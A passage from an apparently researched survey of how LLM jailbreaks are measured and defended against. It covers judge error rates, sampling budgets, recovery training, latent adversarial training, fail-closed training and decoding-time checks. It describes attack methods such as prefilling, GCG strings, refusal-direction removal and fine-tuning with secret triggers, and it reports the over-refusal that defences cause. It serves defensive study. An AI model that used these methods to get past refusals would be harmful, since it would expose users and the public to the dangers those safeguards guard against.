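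Many searches also ran out of time without a result. The researchers report that this share ranged from 41.41% for Llama 3.1 70B to 69.53% for Llama 3.1 8B, though Vicuna must be an exception, since more than 95% of its searches succeeded. For Llama 3.1 8B, all but eight of the 128 searches either succeeded or timed out, so the search ruled out a sufficiently likely harmful answer for only eight requests. Lin, Suri and colleagues therefore present BOA as a tool for finding failures, not for proving that a model is safe.

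The search also depends heavily on the accuracy of its judge. In one measurement, BOA judged about 9,700 texts per request. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless texts, and these errors were independent, BOA would report a false discovery for 62% of requests. Errors must have been much rarer for Llama 2, because the search reported discoveries for only nine requests. They could be more common under top-k sampling, which allows stranger text.

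The way the researchers chose the judge doesn't settle this. They compared several on Llama 2 and kept the one with the highest discovery rate, 70%, against 35% for a simple word filter. A judge could score well on this measure by being more sensitive or by making more false discoveries. Both rates are also much higher than the main result of 7.03% for the same model, so the comparison presumably used different requests or settings.

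### Improving the prompt or drawing more answers

Many attacks spend nearly all their computation on improving a prompt and then draw a single answer from it. Beyer and colleagues treat this as a budgeting problem. With T steps of improvement and nₜ answers drawn after step t, the attacker's total cost must stay within a budget B:

Σₜ (cost of improving the prompt at step t + nₜ × cost of one answer) ≤ B

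One step of the GCG string search takes about as much compute as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens. Across the five attacks in the study, this number ranges from 35 to 392. An attack that runs for hundreds of steps could therefore skip a few and sample many more answers with the same total compute.

The researchers tested these attacks on four small open models with 100 HarmBench requests, saved the prompt from every step, and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. With the same amount of computation, sampling more answers raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. In some cases it matched the original attack with about a hundredth of the computation. The number of answers mattered much more than when or how they were sampled.

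The number of answers sampled per prompt also changed which model looked safer. With one answer, GCG succeeded on 25% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers, the rates were 73% and 65%. The ranking of attack methods could change too. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version of GCG designed only to make the model's first token less predictable did worse than ordinary GCG with one answer (29% against 37%) but better with 50 (84% against 79%). This fits the idea of shallow safety alignment, since making the first token less predictable was often enough to produce a harmful answer among the 50.

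For most attacks, later prompts were hardly better than the first. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, improved its prompts consistently. Even then, the improvement was mostly a drop in refusals, and the other answers stayed about as harmful as before. An attack that samples an answer at each step can therefore appear to be improving its prompts when it is mainly getting more tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of a misleading comparison. The paper that introduced the sampling-settings exploit reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. But the exploit used 392 answers per request, eight at each of its 49 settings, while GCG used only one. GCG had also produced 500 versions of its string, so a fairer comparison would have drawn answers from 392 of them.

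Chouldechova and colleagues recommend repeating the unaltered request as a baseline. Struppek and colleagues did this when they tested prefilling, but the main EOS test had no such baseline.

### How reliable the judges are

More answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The simplest judge checks each answer against a list of refusal phrases. This is fast and repeatable, but it counts irrelevant or incoherent answers as harmful. It can also miss harmful answers, because a model may begin by refusing and then comply.

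Few error rates have been measured for these lists. In the study of added spaces, the list's results matched human judgments on 92.5% of answers, but the sample was small. A list may be much less accurate on unusual answers, such as those Vicuna gave without its chat template.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six more elaborate judges with human labels on two sets of answers. One set contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals, of which people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. These are the results for three of the judges, with some of the error rates worked out from Mu's other figures:

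| Judge | How it decides | Accuracy | Failures counted as successes | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | Splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores each | 95.2% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| StrongReject | Checks for refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is | 93.0% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| JailbreakBench | Gives one overall verdict | 85.5% | 11.7% | 24.7% |

Accuracy can be misleading here because a judge that labelled every answer a failure would score 77.9%. JailbreakBench's judge scored only a little higher, at 85.5%. It labelled 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly, while people had found 73. All three judges ran on the same underlying model, so the differences come from their instructions and scoring. JADES was also the most accurate on the other set, but that set comes from the paper that introduced JADES, so the result may overstate its accuracy.

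Other judges make different kinds of error. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its combination of three automated evaluators agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including 33% of those in biology. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns, compared two judges. Llama Guard wrongly flagged many harmless answers. A GPT judge wrongly flagged far fewer, but its overall agreement with people was lower.

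#### How errors change the reported rate

If α is the true success rate of an attack, the expected measured rate is

α × (share of successes detected) + (1 − α) × (share of failures wrongly flagged)

With the error rates from *AI Security Leaderboard*, a true rate of 1% would appear as about 3%, and a true rate of 50% as about 39%. The same judge can therefore make a safe model look worse and a vulnerable one look better. A tester who knows both error rates can reverse the formula to estimate α.

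Correcting for a judge's errors works only if the error rates used apply to the model and attack being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is 80% accurate on two models, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge makes different errors on each model, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Attacks can also change the judge's errors. One judge flagged answers containing only EOS tokens or unknown-text tokens until the researchers using it filtered them out. A test that adds special tokens to prompts may produce more of these answers than its control.

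#### Why one audit found judges close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a much worse assessment. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers to 100 HarmBench requests, from four open models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four common judges were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining their scores didn't fix this, because the judges made the same mistakes on some kinds of request. Requiring two judges to agree, as Struppek and colleagues did, is thus a weaker safeguard than it appears.

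This doesn't contradict Mu's results, because the audit's human labellers saw only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and left the doubtful cases. The audit therefore can't measure how accurate judges are on all answers, or how many harmful ones they miss. But an attack that draws thousands of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one selects for the same doubtful cases. In one of the audit's comparisons, an attack that draws many answers to slightly altered prompts had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

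The audit reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but reverses their percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts fit the paper's statement that higher harm ratings were rarer, so probably only about a fifth of the flagged answers were harmful.

Beyer and colleagues checked 400 flagged answers from their own experiments. People agreed that 59% of the answers from the greedy baseline were harmful, and 54% of those where only one of many sampled answers had been flagged. Correcting for the wrongly flagged answers lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 25% with one answer, but only from 65% to 62% with 50 answers.

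The second correction is small because successful requests usually had several flagged answers. If each flagged answer has a 54% chance of being truly harmful, and the chances are independent, then three flagged answers give a 90% chance that at least one is harmful. But a judge that misinterprets a request may misjudge every answer to it, and the errors in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did cluster by request, so the true rate for 50 answers could be well below 62%. Beyer and colleagues call their corrected figures a conservative lower bound because the figures leave out harmful answers that the judge missed, but they are a lower bound only if the judge's errors are close to independent.

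### Whether an answer would help an attacker

A harmful answer is useful to an attacker only if it is relevant, detailed and correct. StrongReject and JADES partly measure relevance and detail. JailMeter, another of the judges Mu tested, picks out the relevant parts of an answer and checks whether they are complete enough, but a wrong answer can still pass all of these checks.

Human labels don't necessarily measure how dangerous an answer is, either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had labelers count an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its code wouldn't run or its instructions wouldn't work. That's reasonable for a study of refusals, because a model that tries to help has not refused. But to judge the danger, someone who knows the subject has to check the content, ideally against what an attacker could easily find elsewhere.

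Researchers also need to check whether answering the test requests would break the provider's policy. One published comparison reported a success rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from that category and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

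### Setting up a fair comparison

To test a manipulation such as a prefill or an added token, a tester could draw 50 answers with it and 50 without it for each of 100 clearly harmful requests, or 10,000 answers in all, keeping the temperature, top-k, top-p and length limit the same. The tester could then report both the average harmfulness per answer and the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. Together, these would show whether the manipulation makes most answers more harmful or mainly makes rare failures possible. If the manipulation has many variants, the control without it needs as many tries as all the variants combined.

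People would then label a random sample from each group, including answers that the judge did not flag. Suppose the judge flags 500 of the 5,000 answers in one group, and 80% of those are harmful. If 5% of the other 4,500 are also harmful, the true total is 625, but checking only the flagged answers would give 400. Labelling the two groups separately also shows whether the manipulation has changed the judge's error rate, because such a change could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model's refusals.

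## Training and system changes that make refusals harder to undo

Ordinary safety training rarely shows a model how to continue after a harmful opening, so the most direct fix is to add examples that do. Other fixes include training the model to resist disturbances inside the network, checking its answer as it writes, and limiting what customers can change. Each fix works better against some manipulations than others, and several make the model refuse more harmless requests.

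### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues built training examples that each contain a harmful request, then the first k tokens of a harmful answer, then a refusal. The switch from answer to refusal is so abrupt that the text isn't coherent. Training raises the probability of only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part.

Meta's safety training process isn't public, so the researchers started from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 256 recovery examples, along with ordinary instructions paired with the original model's own answers, so that the model would keep answering those as before. The training minimises

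α × E[ −ln P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −ln P(y | z) ]

where z is an ordinary instruction, y is the original model's answer to it, and α is 0.2. Half of the time k is zero, which gives a normal refusal example. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. These are the attack success rates before and after:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
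| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| 49 sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| 49 sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| GCG string, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG string, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Prefilling, which closely resembles the training examples, hardly worked after the training. GCG strings kept about half of their success on HEx-PHI, perhaps because the string stays in the prompt and can still affect the tokens at which the model would switch to refusing. The model's predictions also moved further from the base model's at later tokens of harmful answers, so the training affected the answer beyond its opening.

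The win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. This test can miss over-refusal because few ordinary instructions sound harmful.

Ma and colleagues group recovery training with backtracking, a 2025 method that also trains models to recover from harmful openings. A model trained this way can produce a special token that discards its text so far, then restart its answer. Someone who runs the model themselves could ban that token.

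#### Longer openings and other models

Qi and colleagues tested openings of up to 40 tokens, well below the 100-token maximum they used in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports a harder test, with openings taken from harmful answers that averaged over 3,500 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the original model refused at most 1.3%. Recovery training therefore still helped at 500 tokens, but much less reliably. The test checked only the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so it would miss refusals that came later or used other words.

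Coalson and Hong tested recovery training on five models against six jailbreaks that change only the prompt. They also measured how often the models answered 50 requests from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Attack success, before | After | XSTest answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 72% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 2.2% | 98% | 26% |
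| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 2.6% | 98% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 39.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 9.0% | 94% | 98% |

After the training, attacks rarely worked on the first three models, but these models also refused most of the XSTest requests, and Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell from 6.4 to 3.8. The training can therefore reduce a model's usefulness far more than one would expect from the AlpacaEval result.

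After the training, Gemma-2-9B still answered harmless requests but was nearly as vulnerable as before. One jailbreak, which disguises the wording of the request, succeeded 82% of the time both before and after. The jailbreak reduced the activation along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored the direction while the model wrote its answer, the success rate fell to 0%. Adding a random vector of the same size instead left it at 80%. This is causal evidence, though for only one model and one attack, that the jailbreak worked by suppressing the refusal direction. Their earlier measurements of activations under attack could not provide such evidence.

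### Latent adversarial training

Recovery training prepares a model for a particular kind of text. Latent adversarial training instead disturbs the model's activations directly. In outline, it solves

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(θ, δ) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for a limited change to its activations, and L for the loss, which is high when the model gives a harmful answer. The inner step finds the change that does most to produce harmful answers, and the outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model refuses anyway. The developer doesn't have to predict which prompts an attacker will use. According to Coalson and Hong, methods of this kind also need much less computation than training on jailbreak prompts.

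Lin, Suri and colleagues tested a model with this training using BOA, their program that searches for harmful answers a model could plausibly produce. With the default decoding settings, BOA found no harmful answers to any of their 128 requests. With top-k sampling (k = 5), it found harmful answers to three requests (2.34%). On the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, it found harmful answers to 24% of requests with the default settings and over 90% with top-k sampling.

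The paper concludes that the defence works at different depths of the answer. But some of the searches may have run out of time, and a model that refused every request would also score 0%.

In Coalson and Hong's tests on five models, latent adversarial training lowered the average success rate of the six jailbreaks from 28.4% to 2.1%, but it also increased over-refusal. The average share of XSTest requests answered fell from 92% to 61%. On Llama-2-7B, which was already cautious, it fell from 72% to 10%.

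Another attack sends up to 7,200 randomly altered versions of a request. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 98% of requests to the original model, 58% after recovery training and 20% after latent adversarial training. Both repaired models therefore still had rare failures.

### Redirecting harmful activations

Circuit breakers are another way to train a model's activations. Coalson and Hong describe them as steering harmful internal states towards nonsensical completions. The model doesn't have to produce a refusal, so the method could in principle stop a harmful answer wherever it begins.

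Ma and colleagues tested X-Boundary, a later method from the same family, against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. One part of its training objective erases harmful representations, and another keeps the rest close to the original. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 86.3%, but the share was only 52.0% on attacks written by people. On Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 46.1% to 64.6%. Over-refusal increased on both models. On XSB, another set of harmless requests, refusals rose from 30.0% to 50.3% on Llama and from 15.6% to 49.1% on Qwen.

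Ma and colleagues developed a competing method, so they had a stake in the comparison. They report that X-Boundary at first had no visible effect on Qwen3, whose activations are about 18 times as large as Llama's. The part of the method that preserves representations depends on their size, so on Qwen3 it overwhelmed the part that erases harmful ones. The researchers had to rescale the preserving part before the method worked. A defence that works on one model can fail on another even with the same stated settings.

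### Training several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong's own method, fail-closed training, aims to stop a model from depending on one internal route to refusal. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a direction in the activations whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove this direction and all those found in earlier rounds whenever the model processes a harmful training request.
3. Train the model to refuse without them, while keeping its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's.

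The second step replaces each activation h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. This extends the subtraction that removes a single refusal direction to several directions. The researchers ran ten rounds with about 10,000 examples each.

After this training, removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 1%. In a control version, each round removed only the newest direction. That model also had several directions that could cause refusals, but removing all of them raised the rate to 97%. The repair therefore depends on training the model to refuse without the earlier directions.

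Only the first five directions from the ten rounds were noticeably active on harmful requests, so the rounds didn't all add equal protection. The finished Llama-3-8B also still depended somewhat on a single direction, since removing a newly computed one raised its attack success rate to 17%, compared with 93% for the original model.

These are averages over the five models and six jailbreaks:

| Training | Attack success | XSTest answered | MT-Bench score |
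|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| Recovery training | 11.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

DeepRefusal combines prefilled openings with the removal of a single refusal direction at random places in the network. Fail-closed training had the lowest attack success rate, though its lead over latent adversarial training could be due to chance (p = 0.051). It also caused less over-refusal than the other methods, but its training data included 200 XSTest requests that were not in the test, which gave it an advantage on this measure. Coalson and Hong report an average compliance rate of 88.5%, but half of that average comes from ordinary instructions that hardly any model refuses.

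In a separate experiment on Gemma-2-2B, giving more weight to preserving the original behaviour raised the share of harmless requests answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, but it also raised attack success from 0.1% to 1.8%. A developer can thus avoid much over-refusal by accepting a small increase in successful attacks.

Prefilling succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on Qwen2.5-14B and both Gemma models, but 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B, depending on the length of the prefilled opening. Yet Llama-3-8B resisted prompt-based jailbreaks best, with a success rate of 0.5%. It apparently had several mechanisms that could trigger a refusal at the start of an answer, but few of them still worked once someone else had written the opening.

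Gemma-2-9B showed nearly the opposite pattern after recovery training. It often recovered from long harmful openings in the *Any-Depth Alignment* tests, but Coalson and Hong found it vulnerable to prompts that suppress its refusal direction. The two groups may have used different trained copies of the model, so the contrast is tentative. Still, resistance to prefilling and to prompt-based jailbreaks seem to need separate tests.

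### Deciding before the reply

In ShallowDefend, a method from Ma and colleagues, the model writes an assessment and a decision before each reply. The decision comes early because a few early tokens largely determine the rest of the answer. The method mainly targets conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns.

In one version, a rule determines the reward. Each training conversation comes from a starting request that the researchers know to be harmful or harmless. The model gets a reward of 1 if its last decision matches that label and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Without the reply requirement, a model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. Another version uses a judge model to score the reply instead.

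These are the results for the version with the rule:

| Model | Safe answers in multi-turn attacks | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| With instructions only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| With training | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| With instructions only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| With training | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

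Telling the models to assess intent and commit to a decision helped, but most of the improvement on Llama came from the training. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision and kept the assessment, the model was less safe against human-written attacks than the original model.

The paper describes the rise in over-refusal as modest, but both trained models refused more than half of the XSB requests. Human-written attacks still got unsafe answers in 41.5% of conversations with Llama and 24.8% with Qwen. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better.

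Changing the sampling settings had little effect. Over twelve samples for each of 104 direct requests, the trained models almost never chose to comply. The untrained Llama chose to comply in only a few samples, and about two thirds of those led to harmful answers.

Ma and colleagues also forced a refusal decision and then prefilled the start of a harmful reply. The untrained models quickly lost most of their safety. The trained Llama resisted short openings but gradually became less safe as they got longer, while the trained Qwen was only slightly safer than the untrained version. The method is meant for attackers who control only the user's messages, and its protection is limited against those who can also write the start of the model's reply.

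### Checking or changing an answer during decoding

Developers can add a check to the software that generates the answer, without changing the model's parameters. *Any-Depth Alignment* periodically inserts the template's marker for the assistant's turn and checks how the model responds. In one version, the software makes a temporary copy of the answer every 100 tokens or so, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and continues the original answer.

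The other version doesn't generate extra text. A linear classifier reads the activations at the inserted marker and stops the answer if they indicate harm. The researchers trained it on activations from 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations. They report these results:

- The classifier stopped nearly 100% of harmful answers on the open models tested, even after openings of 2,500 tokens.
- It lowered the success rate of four prompt-based jailbreaks from over 50% to below 3%.
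- The version that generates extra text raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after 500 harmful tokens. Without it, the rate was below 25% after only 100.

The extra-text version worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model, because it depends on the model's own tendency to refuse. The classifier still worked on these models. The researchers report almost no over-refusal on ordinary benchmarks and negligible added computation. Writing 20 tokens at every check could increase the number of tokens generated by up to a fifth, though the software reuses most of the earlier computation. If a service shows text as the model writes it, users could read up to 100 harmful tokens before the next check.

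Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, revise the whole answer at once instead of stopping it. Their method, SEA, starts from the logits of an ordinary answer and changes them in small steps to raise

ln P(y | x) + w × r(x, y)

where P is the original model's probability for answer y, r is a score from a separate reward model, and w sets the weight of that score. A small random change at each step helps the search explore. Since the method adjusts all positions together, a harmful first word doesn't determine the later ones as it does in normal decoding.

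In a small prefilling test with 50 harmful requests and openings of three lengths, the attack never succeeded on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with SEA. With only 50 requests per length, the true success rate at any one length could still be as high as 5.8%. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward was much less effective at stopping the attack, because every answer continued from the same harmful opening.

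The full method took about 6 to 9 seconds per answer on an 8-billion-parameter model and used 48 gigabytes of memory on each of two large processors. Generating 64 answers and choosing the best took about as long but used much less memory. With the full method, users also can't see the answer until the revision is finished.

SafeDecoding uses a second model to steer the choice of each token. Such defences may not stop attacks that prefill the model's answer. Jiang and colleagues found that one such attack, message overflow, still worked most of the time.

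### Limits set by the service

A company that runs a model can also block some attacks by not letting customers prefill responses or change the sampling settings. This requires no retraining and doesn't by itself cause over-refusal, but it leaves the model's weaknesses in place, and customers can still repeat a request or imitate special tokens in plain text.

An output classifier covers more cases than recovery training because it checks the text regardless of how the answer began. *Any-Depth Alignment* compares the two on Gemma-2-9B with 500 harmful tokens already in the answer. Llama Guard 4 flagged 91% to 95% of these cases, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 96% to almost 100%. Recovery training led to a refusal in at most 61%.

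Classifiers also flag some harmless text. In the same comparison, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 1.3% of answers on XSTest but 13.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Even a low error rate can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests would lead to harmful answers. A classifier that catches 95% of those answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 950 harmful answers and 9,990 harmless ones.

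A classifier that checks only the complete answer may act after the user has read it, unless the service holds the text back. Checking the answer in shorter pieces avoids much of the delay but takes more computation.

A company can combine safety training with a classifier that checks the model's answers. If the model gives a harmful answer to 5% of attacks and the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers, 0.25% of attacks succeed, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, since an attacker can search for prompts that defeat both. False alarms also add up, because either the model or the classifier can block a harmless request.

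### Retraining by the user

Service limits don't protect a downloaded model, because its user controls every step. The user can leave out any classifier, as well as *Any-Depth Alignment* and SEA, which are both part of the software that runs the model.

Training repairs stay with a downloaded model because they change its parameters. Fail-closed training also makes one kind of tampering harder. Removing a refusal direction raised the rate of harmful responses to about 75% on average in four original models, but to only 2.5% after this training. However, users can also retrain the model. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning it on harmful examples could still undo its refusals.

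A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers has more control, because it also chooses the training objective. Qi and colleagues designed one that limits changes to the first few tokens of an answer. It multiplies the usual training signal at each token by

2 / (1 + (P_new / P_old)^β)

where P_old is the probability the original model gives to the training token and P_new is the probability after the training so far. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more likely. Suppose a token has become ten times as likely as before. With a β of 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, its weight is 0.02. With a β of 0.1, the value for all tokens after the fifth, it is 0.89. The first token has an intermediate β of 0.5.

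These are the attack success rates after fine-tuning with the ordinary and the limited objective:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B, ordinary | Limited | Gemma-7B, ordinary | Limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers after a secret trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
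| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The third row gives the rate when the trigger is present. The limit had little effect on how well the models learned most harmless tasks, although Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 37.4% with the limit and 41.7% without it. The limit works only where the company runs the fine-tuning, because someone with a downloaded copy can fine-tune it with the ordinary objective.
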